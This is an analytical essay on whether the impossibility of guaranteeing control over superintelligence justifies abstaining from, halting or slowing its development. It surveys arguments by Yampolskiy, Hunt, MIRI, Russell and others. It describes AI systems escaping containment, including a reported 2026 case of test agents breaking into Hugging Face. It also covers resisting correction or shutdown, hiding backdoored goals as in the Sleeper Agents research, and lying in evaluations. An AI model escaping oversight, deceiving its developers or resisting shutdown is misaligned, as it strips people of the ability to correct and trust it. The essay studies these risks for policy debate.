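# Does imperfect control of advanced AI justify not building it?

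## How the argument runs from imperfect control to not building

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, though several leading AI companies say they intend to. Researchers have argued for years about whether people could control such a system, which means keeping a lasting ability to direct, correct and stop it. Some hold that nobody can ever guarantee this control, and conclude that nobody should build superintelligence. Others accept that there is no guarantee but reject the conclusion.

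Tam Hunt, a public policy lawyer and philosopher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, make the whole argument in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), a short article in the science magazine Nautilus. They start from an AI system that can improve itself and soon becomes far more intelligent than humans. To control it, they write, people would have to explain its choices, predict them, and verify that the explanations and predictions are right. But nobody can explain even why a present-day model gives one output and not another. Nor could people predict exactly what a superintelligence would do to reach its goals, because they would have to be as intelligent as it is. Verification would then fail too, because there would be no explanations or predictions to check.

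Hunt and Yampolskiy also answer the obvious objections. They argue that a system programmed to be benevolent could reprogram itself or persuade someone to do it, and that nobody could unplug a system that had foreseen the attempt and was running as many copies in the cloud. OpenAI had just promised a fifth of its computing power to solving alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend, but Hunt and Yampolskiy reply that the problem has no solution. They say the best anyone can hope for is "safer AI", and they compare building it to Russian roulette "with a live round in almost every chamber". They therefore advise an immediate pause while people think about what they are doing.

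The argument makes a weak claim, that people's ability to explain, predict and verify AI is limited, so they can have only "probabilistic confidence" in their control of it. It also makes a strong claim, that no solution can exist and AI will almost certainly escape human control before long if development continues. A reader can easily accept the weak claim and doubt the strong one. The roulette image illustrates the strong claim. Five live rounds in a six-chamber revolver give an 83 percent chance of death, but Hunt and Yampolskiy offer no calculation that produces a figure of that size.

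### The steps, and what each one needs

Written out, the inference looks like this:

1. No guarantee of control exists. Nobody can prove, or assure in some equivalent way, that control will never fail under any circumstances.
2. So control will fail in practice.
3. So catastrophe follows, or is too likely to accept.
4. So people should not build superintelligence, or should stop trying to.

Every step leans on something that the list leaves out.

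Step 1 assumes that control requires full explanation and exact prediction. This is plausible for a guarantee, which has to cover every circumstance, but less plausible for control in the ordinary sense. A taxi passenger decides where the taxi goes without being able to predict which streets the driver will choose. The reply is that passenger and driver are about equally intelligent, whereas Hunt and Yampolskiy compare people facing a superintelligence to an ant trying to control a football game. Their claim is therefore about superintelligence, not AI in general. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy calls a simple tic-tac-toe program fully controllable.

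It is easy to make a mistake in going from step 1 to step 2, and an example from dog training may help. No trainer can teach every dog to come when called, since a single dog that can't learn is enough to make this true. That is no reason to distrust an old labrador that has come every time for nine years. The labrador does disprove a different claim, that no trainer can teach any dog to come.

Failures also differ in how likely they are. The labrador might bolt one day when a firework goes off, so failure is possible. A young beagle on the scent of a rabbit will probably ignore the call, so failure is likely. A deaf dog will never answer a shout, so failure is certain. It is certain because of a fact about that dog, which nobody could have inferred from the general truth about dogs and trainers.

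The lack of a guarantee shows only that superintelligence is like the labrador. To reach step 2, the argument needs a further premise that makes superintelligence like the deaf dog, or at least the beagle. Hunt and Yampolskiy mostly rely on the gap in intelligence. They also hint at a premise about time. Citing the philosopher Toby Ord, they say that people must weigh the risks of AI over every decade to come, not just the next one or two, and a small chance of failure that keeps recurring may add up to a large one. Either premise might be true, but neither is part of step 1. The theorems of computability theory that writers often cite here show that no single procedure gives the right answer about every possible program, so they have the same form as the general truth about dogs.

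### Losing control and losing everything

Step 3 depends on what counts as losing control. In the sense that best suits this argument, a control failure is an event in which people lose the ability to direct, correct or stop a system, whether or not catastrophe follows. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), uses a similar definition, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That wording allows for cases in which they regain control the next day. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use "loss of control" only for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

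*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) adopts Yampolskiy's definition, on which developers have lost control once they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. On this definition, step 2 follows almost immediately from the argument's starting premise that nobody can predict a superintelligence. Step 3 is then the hard one to establish, because a system can be unpredictable without being harmful. The Safety Report's definition requires people to have lost control permanently. This makes step 3 easier to establish, since permanent loss of control is much closer to catastrophe, but it makes step 2 harder. The argument would equivocate if it used the looser definition in step 2 and the stricter one in step 3.

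A recent case shows how much the two can differ. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test escaped their confinement and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's August 2026 incident report, the company traced the attack to its own agents about a week later and moved to contain them. The agents had been acting outside the limits people had set for them for some days, and the result was a break-in.

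Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) tried to classify such differences in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They took twelve concrete scenarios from the literature and rated each on how many people it would affect and how badly, and on how hard it would be to interrupt. They then defined three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" covers events that do some harm and are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people could still contain, though perhaps with great difficulty. Only "strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, with human extinction as the example. They warn that the boundaries are not exact. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), even when regaining control is impossible, the outcome will not always be extinction or catastrophe, though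 it is likely to be a bad future that nobody can undo.

So step 3 needs the premise that people who lose control of the AI also lose what they care about. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that writers on the subject often imply this without making clear how it would happen. They define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, control has levels, so people may lose it over some lower-level matter and keep it over the things that matter more to them. But the definition also gives reason to worry about AI systems far below superintelligence, which could disrupt people's ability to get what they need without "taking control" of anything.

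Hunt and Yampolskiy give a reason for expecting the worst: much stronger beings have generally crushed or subjugated the weaker ones they met. That record is a fair reason for alarm, but it comes from humans and other animals, and it doesn't give a probability for a machine whose aims people have at least tried to shape. Hunt and Yampolskiy also allow for an outcome that is neither control nor extinction, saying that the best people can hope for is "benign neglect".

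### A shorter route to the same conclusion

The second half of step 3, "or is too likely to accept", involves a value judgment. The probability of a catastrophe is a question of fact, but whether that probability is too high to accept depends on what people value and what they would get in return for the risk, and no theorem can settle that.

Hunt and Yampolskiy write that with stakes this high, "it is not acceptable to have only probabilistic confidence". If that is right, the argument can skip step 2. Nobody has to show that control will fail, or even that it probably will, because only a guarantee is acceptable and there isn't one. This argument is simpler than the four-step version, and it depends almost entirely on requiring a guarantee.

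The standard is very strict. Its proponents acknowledge that people have only probabilistic confidence in mathematical proofs and ordinary software, so the rule would forbid anything that could cause harm on this scale, however small the chance. Someone who thinks very few human projects put everyone at risk may find that reasonable. Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants do not require zero risk, and someone who thinks as they do will want to know how likely the harm is before deciding.

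They also appeal to the precautionary principle, which in their version requires positive proof of safety before anyone releases a new technology. Companies would have to show that a system is safe, rather than critics having to show that it is dangerous. This can be a milder demand than a guarantee, depending on how much evidence counts as proof.

### Never, not yet, or more slowly

Step 4 has its own premises. One is that the danger begins when advanced AI is built, not only when it is released. Hunt and Yampolskiy state the precautionary principle in terms of release, but the Hugging Face agents escaped during a test, which gives the premise some support. Another is that waiting does little harm. Hunt and Yampolskiy write that "there's no hurry", but a person who expects superintelligence to cure diseases or prevent other disasters will disagree. A third is that people can stop building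 it. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a letter asking for a pause, but leading companies did not heed it, as Greg Otto of the news site CyberScoop recalls.

"Do not build, or stop" also conflates policies that need different support. Abstention means never building superintelligence. A halt means stopping until stated conditions are met. A slowdown means continuing more slowly.

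Abstention needs the strongest premise, which is that no later discovery could make superintelligence acceptable, either because control is impossible or because the remaining risk will always be too high. Abstention need not extend to other AI. Yampolskiy told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that "a pause is not enough" and called for a permanent ban, but he is happy for people to keep building narrow systems that do one job, such as working out how proteins fold.

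The case for a halt requires only that nobody has yet shown superintelligence to be safe. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, told another podcast, Clearer Thinking, that superhuman AI would be deadly if people built it soon with "anything remotely like modern methods". His claim is about present methods and understanding, and it leaves open that better ones may come. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, likewise calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. Bloomberg Law covered the statement under the headline *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), but a ban with conditions for lifting it is a halt. If control is impossible,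 nobody can ever meet those conditions, and the halt amounts to abstention.

The case for a slowdown can rest on a less dire view of the present course than the case for a halt, but it does depend on researchers using the extra months or years to lower the probability of failure. Someone who believes that control is impossible would expect a slowdown only to delay failure.

This makes the ending of the Nautilus essay a little odd. The essay argues that the control problem has no solution, but it ends by recommending that we pause and consider, which is what one would advise if a solution might still turn up. Yampolskiy has held the same view of control throughout and drawn at least three policies from it: in 2020 that limited moratoriums and partial bans were worth considering, in 2023 a pause, and in 2026 a permanent ban. The policy must therefore depend partly on a judgement about how much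 risk is tolerable and what the alternatives are.

There are three main positions on these choices. The first is that people should never build superintelligence, because nobody can guarantee control of it and nothing less than a guarantee is enough. The second is that people should stop developing it now and resume only if someone shows that it is safe, which may or may not be possible. The third is that control of every powerful technology is imperfect, and that people should build superintelligence while measuring the risk and keeping it low.

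## The case that no guarantee of control means no superintelligence

People who hold the first position believe that superintelligence would need a guarantee of control and can never have one. The fullest defence is Yampolskiy's 2020 paper, which he revised for a journal as *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He begins by arguing that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they put resources into it, but that his fellow AI safety researchers skipped this step. He says nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that people could control a superintelligence.

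### The hardest version of the problem

Yampolskiy wants to judge control by the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself to become more capable, just as cryptographers judge a cipher by the best attack anyone could mount on it. A method that worked on a self-improving superintelligence would also work on anything weaker. He also thinks people will eventually have to face the worst case.

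Starting with the hardest case is a sensible way to look for a solution, but it is less useful for showing that none exists. A method that can control the hardest case should also work on easier ones, but even a perfect proof that self-improving superintelligence is uncontrollable would not settle whether weaker systems can be controlled. Yampolskiy leaves the average and easy cases to future work. Someone might also propose a system that is far more intelligent than people but cannot modify itself. To argue against that proposal, he would need his other arguments or the prediction that somebody will eventually build a self-modifying system.

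He also sets a demanding standard for control, under which people must stay in charge, stay safe, and still benefit from something more intelligent than they are. To show how these aims conflict, he imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. Under "explicit" control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under "implicit" control, it pulls onto the shoulder first. Under "aligned" control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under "delegated" control, the passenger says nothing, and the car stops at the gym because a workout would do them good.

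A passenger decides less as a self-driving car takes over more of the judgement. Yampolskiy offers proofs that no arrangement gives people both complete safety and complete control. In *The Uncontrollability of AI*, his popular summary of the paper for Daily Philosophy, he writes that humanity can be "protected or respected, but not both". This trade-off is easy to recognise whether or not the proofs hold.

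Even a kind superintelligence would therefore count as a failure of control. Yampolskiy compares people living under one to babies, who have much more capable parents looking after them but are not in charge of anything. He grants that losing control this way need not mean extinction. A reader who would be happy to live that way could accept everything he says about control and still want to build superintelligence. The case for abstention therefore rests partly on how much people value running their own affairs.

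### No partial safety and no second chance

Yampolskiy moves from "no guarantee" to "not acceptable" in one sentence of the 2020 paper, writing that where the potential impacts are existential, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Extinction can't be partial, whereas seat belts can save some drivers and not others. But safety also depends on probability, and a one in a million chance of extinction is much safer than one in ten. The same paper even describes a compromise in which people give up some of a system's capability in return for some control over it. Yampolskiy says the resulting system could be very beneficial and carry "only a limited degree of risk".

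The inconsistency matters less to Yampolskiy than it might, because he doesn't think the probability is low. Other writers argue that even a tiny chance of losing everything deserves attention because the loss would be so large. Yampolskiy says this understates the danger, since without an effective safety program a misaligned AI is "an almost guaranteed event". He also puts the chance of extinction above 99 percent. He told The Great Simplification in September 2026 that this number "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence", so it isn't a measurement.

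Yampolskiy also rejects partial safety because ordinary security depends on surviving the failures. In a 2024 interview (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Lex Fridman Podcast), he gave the example of someone whose account is hacked, who gets a new password and a new credit card and moves on. He said that with existential risks "you only get one chance", because a control failure that killed everyone would leave nobody to fix anything.

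Fridman asked whether people could keep anticipating new dangers and defending against them, as they do in cybersecurity. Yampolskiy replied that "we can definitely keep up for a while," but not indefinitely, because the gap in intelligence eventually becomes too big and an attacker needs only one opening among everything the defender has to protect. He also told The Great Simplification that no one has ever managed to produce a human who is guaranteed to be safe. An employee may steal data, and a spouse may cheat. In his view, society copes because humans are roughly equal in power, so a group can restrain any one of them. He expects this to stop working against something "a million times smarter".

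OpenAI got a second chance with the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because it found them and moved to contain them. That would not reassure Yampolskiy, who said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that developers have not made any system safe at its own level of capability, and that failures do limited damage today only because the systems have limited capabilities. He accepts that people may get several attempts at the easier control problems. The disagreement is over whether the lessons will still work on the hard one, and he expects they won't.

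### Endless failures and endless controllers

Yampolskiy thinks more testing would not help. A narrow system can fail in a finite number of ways, so its makers can at least in theory find and fix them all, but a general system can fail in infinitely many. However many failures developers patch, infinitely many remain, and each patch may introduce a new weakness. On The Great Simplification, he gave the example of a tool that schedules flights. Its makers can check that it never books a departure later than the date the traveller needs to arrive. Nobody can write such checks for a system that does new physics, because nobody knows what it will invent.

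An endless list of possible failures can still have a tiny total probability if the later ones are unlikely enough. If the first has a chance of one in two million, and each one after it is half as likely as the one before, the chances add up to one in a million. People can also prove things about infinitely many cases at once, such as that the sum of any two even numbers is even. The argument does show that nobody can establish safety just by testing one case after another, which is a serious problem if testing is all that developers have.

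Yampolskiy also thinks that a mechanism able to control a superintelligence would have to be at least as smart as the superintelligence. Another mechanism would then have to control that one, and so on without end. People would need a controlled "super-superintelligence" before they could build a controlled superintelligence.

The regress begins only if a controller has to match the thing it controls. Someone who could never solve a hard sudoku can check a finished one in a minute, which suggests that a weaker mind can sometimes supervise a stronger one. But this works only where the weaker mind can recognise a right answer, and people might not be able to do that with new physics.

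Some researchers object that people don't need to be able to control every possible superintelligence, because they can choose which kind to build. Yampolskiy agrees in theory, but says that in practice the builders will mostly be people who care little about safety. He gives the example of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which might draw 10,000 people to its main event and 100 to a safety workshop. He calculates that even if the safety researchers are ten times as productive as their colleagues, there is only about a 9 percent chance that one of them builds the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can do.

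A few rich companies are far more likely than anyone else to build AGI, but the calculation assumes that any conference attendee might build it, with a probability proportional to their productivity. Two of these companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, began with safety as a declared purpose, so their share of safety-minded staff matters much more than the share at a conference. That purpose may or may not have made their systems safer.

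### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that control is possible. Ideally he wants a constructive proof, one that shows how to build the controller and not just that a controller could exist. This is a reasonable rule for policy, because a company that wants to take a risk on everyone's behalf should have to justify it. But he claims both that nobody has shown control to be possible and that no controllable design exists. The second claim is much stronger, and by his own rule he has to prove it.

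Yampolskiy's paper quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, as writing that calling something impossible is a strong claim because it covers every approach anyone will ever think of. Yampolskiy isn't entirely consistent about whether control is impossible. He writes that "no such design is possible", but a little later says only that advanced systems appear never to be fully controllable.

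He says a mathematical proof that AI safety is at least theoretically possible would refute him. He also predicts that every future safety mechanism will eventually fail in some way. No mechanism could ever prove that prediction wrong, since one that has worked for fifty years may fail in the fifty-first. An earlier work of his, which the paper quotes, advises anyone whose security system has not failed to "just wait longer". In 2026 he told The Great Simplification that if the companies did work out how to control superintelligence, "that would solve the whole problem". He didn't say what evidence, short of a proof, would convince him that they had.

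### Narrow AI and a permanent ban

As an alternative to superintelligence, Yampolskiy suggested in 2020 that researchers investigate a collection of powerful narrow systems. Each would be easier to control than a general system, and together they might do a general system's work. People would keep at least one important job, as the general thinkers. In 2026 he described a simpler proposal to The Great Simplification, in which people would use separate single-purpose models as tools. He thinks this would bring all the economic and scientific benefits, and that developers could still get rich.

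If he is right about the benefits, we would lose very little by not building superintelligence, and that strengthens his case more than any theorem could. But he gives no evidence that a set of single-purpose tools would do everything people hope for from superintelligence. He also needs a way to distinguish such tools from superintelligence. The 2020 paper leaves it to later researchers to draw clear boundaries between controllable and uncontrollable systems, and nobody could enforce a ban without them. In 2026 he gave a rough test based on training, under which developers should not train a model on all available data or try to make it as capable as possible. A collection of narrow systems that together behave like a general one would pass this test but might be just as dangerous.

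Yampolskiy's policy has hardened much more than his argument. In 2020, he went no further than moratoriums and partial bans. He also told safety researchers not to give up, and called for more researchers and more funding, because "we can make AI safer in proportion to our efforts". In 2024, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast: "The only way to win this game is not to play it." By September 2026, he wanted a permanent ban, saying on The Great Simplification: "You never create general superintelligence."

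The permanent ban fits Yampolskiy's premises better than his earlier advice did, since he thinks a moratorium could never safely end. The 2020 paper already contained a hint of this stricter position, in a quotation from another writer who treats even planning an ethically inadequate superintelligence as conspiracy to commit a crime against humanity. Yampolskiy can still consistently support safety research as a precaution in case people build superintelligence anyway.

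A ban has to cover everyone. Yampolskiy accepts the companies' reasoning that if one stops alone, the others will carry on, so he wants the United States and China to press them all to stop together. He argues that both governments have a selfish reason to do this. He told The Great Simplification that whoever creates something more capable than all humans combined is "not in charge anymore". This should persuade leaders who already believe him about control, but those who think control would probably work may see superintelligence as a way to gain power.

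### Whether safety research makes things worse

Hunt, his co-author on the Nautilus essay, draws a harsher conclusion about the research. In Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion essay written after November 2023, Hunt argues that people will only ever have probabilistic solutions. He expects AGI to turn into superintelligence "essentially overnight" and then exploit any hole in its controls, however small. He therefore thinks that executive orders, industry standards and safety teams cannot make it safe, but can let everyone keep building in the belief that somebody will have the answer in time. He wants a worldwide pause in developing the most advanced models while people debate the issue collectively.

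Hunt raised the demand for near-perfect solutions with Jan Leike, whom he describes as OpenAI's head of AI safety. Leike answered that nothing in the real world is perfect, but that some things are good enough and others are not. Hunt then asked what would happen if superintelligence arrived before anyone had even a strong probabilistic solution. "You already know the answer to this question," Leike said. Leike evidently shared some of Hunt's fear but did not think a solution had to be near-perfect.

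Yampolskiy and Hunt also disagreed about how much research could help. According to Scientific American, Yampolskiy guessed that it might raise the chance of aligned and controllable AI from 1 percent to 2 percent. Hunt thought a rise from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely. Both guesses double the chance, but Hunt's adds practically nothing. If he is right, even slightly encouraging developers would outweigh any benefit from the research. The disagreement hardly affects whether to build superintelligence, because even a 2 percent chance of success would be a terrible bet.

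Hunt offers little evidence that companies would have moved more slowly without safety research. He gets some support from Yampolskiy, who complained to The Great Simplification that companies test their models, report that the models lie, cheat and try to escape, and then release them anyway. But those reports are some of the best public evidence of danger, so ending the research would deprive Hunt's side of that evidence.

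Hunt doesn't say what would change his mind. Since he rejects probabilistic solutions, a record of very rare failures presumably wouldn't be enough, and he would need to see a method that is guaranteed to work. His argument is also weaker if AI takes several years to become superintelligent, because people might then have time to find and fix flaws in their solutions, which would make imperfect solutions more useful than he allows.

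### Drift without a villain

Yampolskiy and Hunt mostly worry about a superintelligence that outwits people. The philosopher Forrest Landry has a different worry, which would remain even if the AI wished people well. Remmelt Ellen explains it in the online essay *The Control Problem* (2023) and credits Landry with all the technical argument.

Ellen uses "AGI" to mean machinery that learns, maintains itself and makes its own parts without needing people. Parts wear out, so such machinery would have to run everything from mines to chip factories. Its hardware and software would keep changing as it replaced components and learned. Some of these changes would happen to make the surroundings more suitable for the machinery. Those changes would tend to last and spread, much as useful mutations do, without people or the AI having to plan it.

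Machines and people need different surroundings. Factories heat silicon dioxide above 1,400°C to make chips, and the chips run best when they are extremely cold, while people need something near room temperature. Temperature is relatively easy to manage because a machine can measure and regulate it. Ellen is more concerned about the many other conditions that nothing is monitoring.

To prevent the drift, an AI would have to detect its effects on the world, model them, predict where they lead, compare the result with what people need, and correct the difference. Ellen argues that it would miss something at every stage and that the omissions would compound, gradually moving conditions out of the range in which people can live. Landry estimates that this would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years.

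Ellen's argument, if it worked, would supply something that Yampolskiy's lacks. Ellen claims that nobody could ever give a sound statistical guarantee that the risk of human extinction would stay below a reasonable limit. This rules out good probabilistic assurance as well as perfect assurance, and Ellen thinks it is reason enough never to build AGI. Ellen also claims that the risk approaches certainty over the long term.

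But the essay leaves out the formal reasoning to stay brief, and its claims badly need it. One reader objected that a well-designed AI would notice the drift and choose to do something else, or even shut itself down. Ellen answered that the AI could not track and correct so many effects. Whether that is right depends largely on how many it would have to correct. A gardener can keep orchids alive through the winter by controlling the heat, light and water in a greenhouse, without following every movement of the air. Ellen would presumably reply that the greenhouse isn't evolving to suit something other than orchids.

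Another reader called the argument plausible but not logically necessary, and added that the machines could use the rest of the solar system. Ellen replied that the reader was still thinking about what robots might decide, while the argument is about selection that nobody decides on. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen limits the claim to standardised hardware, so it would not apply to a system built like a human body, from the proteins up. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, takes no position on whether the argument is true, though its author became less sceptical while studying it.

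*On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* summarises Landry's claim that keeping AGI aligned from outside is "strictly impossible" in the long term. Years of good behaviour could not refute that claim, so a critic would have to find a false premise or a mistake in the reasoning. Ellen allows that the problem could still turn out to be solvable, but a refutation would have to show, from premises that match the physical world, that more control is possible than is necessary, and that this holds over centuries. Ellen observes that building an AGI and seeing whether people died would be a more direct test, but it could not be repeated.

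## The case for a halt until safety has been shown

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also believe that people would get only one attempt at superintelligence, but they don't think success is impossible. They wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes, "None of this is about anything being impossible in principle." He thinks we could probably build an aligned superintelligence if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that turned out to work. He fears that companies will build superintelligence without that knowledge.

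Yudkowsky would settle for "a significant chance of there being any survivors" rather than a guarantee of safety, but he thinks present methods can't provide even that. His case for stopping therefore requires good reasons to think that failure is likely, but not the strict standard that Yampolskiy and Tam Hunt rely on.

### Why MIRI expects failure

The argument in the book and in MIRI's *The Problem*, an online essay, goes roughly like this:

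1. Developers grow AI systems by training them, and can neither choose nor check the goals that result.
2. So a superintelligence made this way would very probably pursue goals that nobody intended.
3. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would resist correction and be able to defeat people, and few of the goals it might have would leave anyone alive.
4. People could not learn from that failure, so the first attempt that matters has to succeed.
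5. So if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, the likely result is human extinction.

Few researchers dispute that developers grow AI systems. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and nobody writes the result or fully understands it. Soares told Clearer Thinking that it is a bit like growing an organism. Growing something isn't alarming in itself. Nobody designed yeast, but bakers get a decent loaf almost every time because people have learned from thousands of years of failed loaves. MIRI thinks nobody can learn from repeated failures in this way with superintelligence.

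The claim that the goals would be wrong rests on how training works. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour while training lasts. MIRI's main example is natural selection, which favoured only leaving descendants but produced people who like sugar and fat, because those tastes once led their ancestors to nourishing food. People later invented junk food, which satisfies the same tastes with little nourishment. MIRI expects an AI to pick up similar stand-ins for what its developers wanted, and expects that pursuing them will no longer achieve what the developers wanted once the AI is clever enough to have new options.

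Unlike natural selection, though, developers can look ahead and change the test when it starts to go wrong. MIRI replies that training away visible bad behaviour may only teach a system to hide it, and cites Anthropic's 2024 "Sleeper Agents" research, in which a model did not reveal its secret instructions during evaluations. The experiment is good evidence that developers could miss a bad goal. But because the researchers put the instructions there on purpose, it provides little evidence of how often ordinary training would create one.

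MIRI uses the chess program Stockfish to explain why the wrong goals would be so dangerous. Stockfish has no feelings about its opponent, and it keeps playing to win whatever the opponent does. A superintelligence that pursued its goal as persistently would treat any attempt to change the goal or switch the system off as an obstacle. It would also have uses for the land, energy and materials that people depend on. MIRI compares the possible goals to lottery tickets because nearly all of them would turn out badly for people.

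Training doesn't give an AI random goals, however. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, pointed out to the US Senate (*Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, 2023) that language models learn to imitate humans and so probably acquire human-like objectives. This didn't comfort him, because nobody can tell which objectives they acquire. But it does mean that we can't learn much by counting all the possible goals about which ones training is likely to produce.

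The most distinctive part of the argument is the need to succeed on the first attempt. MIRI observes that watching someone play a board game, when they know you are there, won't show you whether they would abuse great power. Similarly, a system that behaves well when it has no real chance to take over may not behave well when it has one. MIRI also thinks many of the problems don't appear at all in weaker systems.

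Engineers sometimes succeed on the first try. They have landed probes on planets where none had landed before, because they understood the physics and could test the parts on Earth. MIRI agrees that a theory could in principle predict, from an AI's behaviour in training, what it would do with real power, but thinks the field is nowhere near having one. Its argument therefore supports a halt only until researchers find such a theory, because the argument's premises would then no longer all be true.

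Some people who work closely with the AI companies accept at least the conditional part of this argument. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board in September 2026. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects that "we will permanently lose control of it". Someone can believe that and keep building in the hope that better alignment will arrive in time. MIRI doubts it will and wants a worldwide halt.

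Yudkowsky and Soares would not accept a single international laboratory, even with a ban everywhere else. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, a page on their book's website, they argue that a team of alchemists can't turn lead into gold any better than one alchemist can.

### Making developers show that the risk is low

Someone who doubts these premises may still favour a halt because they think the burden of proof lies with the companies. *Affirmative safety* (2024) describes this as normal practice in high-risk industries with mature risk management, where developers or manufacturers must show that their activities keep risks below an acceptable level. Russell asked the Senate to require the same of AI developers before they release a system, and said governments already regulate nuclear power, aviation and medicines this way.

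The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* applies the idea to development as well as release. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which would last at least until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed the statement when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* covered it.

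The wording is stricter than it may look. Scientists would have to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, which is a prediction about the people who will build it. They might agree that it can be built safely and still not trust any existing company to do it. Both conditions are also necessary for lifting the prohibition, but the signatories don't promise that it will end once both are met.

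Russell signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence. Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes him as saying that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He sees it as a request for adequate safety measures, but in practice it would still forbid companies to build superintelligence until they had them.

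Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, explained how the rule might work in a debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI (The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*). A company would give numerical estimates of its system's benefits and harms. Independent experts with no money at stake would then decide whether the harms were small enough. Tegmark thinks a law could set this rule without defining superintelligence, because it would only need to list the harms that society won't accept.

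His example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He wrongly said it harmed more than 100,000 American babies. The usual estimate is about 10,000 babies worldwide. Very few of them were American, because the US regulator was not satisfied that the drug was safe and kept it off the market, which supports his point much better than his own version does.

The burden of proof and MIRI's argument each address a weakness in the other. If developers had to prove every new product safe, we would have very few new products, so there has to be a reason to be so strict about this one. MIRI provides it by describing a disaster that nobody could repair. MIRI's argument depends on predictions about a machine that doesn't exist, and plenty of sensible people doubt them, but their doubt isn't enough to show that building it is safe. Someone who gives MIRI only a one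 in ten chance of being right and still supports building the machine is accepting nearly a one in ten chance of extinction from that source alone.

### Putting a number on the risk

Halting development until the risk is "low enough" requires a way to measure the risk and a limit on it. Tegmark and three of his students at MIT have proposed a measure called the "Compton constant", which they define as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. They want companies to calculate it. It is named after the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered the odds that the first atomic bomb test would set fire to the atmosphere. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," Tegmark said in The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). He added that a shared estimate from several companies would create the "political will" for worldwide safety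 rules.

That last hope depends on the result of the calculation. Tegmark's own calculation gave 90 percent, but a company with billions of dollars invested would have a strong incentive to choose assumptions that gave a much smaller number. The independent experts he described to Ball would therefore have to check the company's calculation, which they could do only if there were an accepted method.

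Russell has proposed a limit on the extinction risk from AI. In his pre-trial testimony of 2 December 2025 in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said that the extinction risk people would accept as reasonable is "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". He thinks the risk from AI should be no higher than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards.

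He reached a similar figure with a different argument in an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. He took one in ten million per year as the highest meltdown risk people should accept from nuclear power, and reasoned that the limit for extinction should be ten to 100 times stricter, somewhere from one in 100 million to one in a billion.

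The asteroid comparison is the better of the two. The other depends on the meltdown figure, and people who make this argument disagree about it. In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Koch reports Russell's example as one in a million per year, while Tegmark told Ball that American law requires less than one meltdown in 10,000 years. By the same reasoning, Tegmark's figure would allow an extinction risk of up to one in 100,000 per year, a thousand times Russell's ceiling. It is also odd to treat extinction as only ten or a hundred times worse than a meltdown, since a comparison based on the number of deaths would give a much lower ceiling.

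Russell concluded that today's AI is "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". The multiple is hard to reproduce. Chief executives have put the risk at 10 to 25 percent, and 10 percent is ten million times Russell's ceiling of one in 100 million. Spreading the 10 percent over ten years reduces the multiple to a million. Even if the executives' estimates were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be well above his ceiling.

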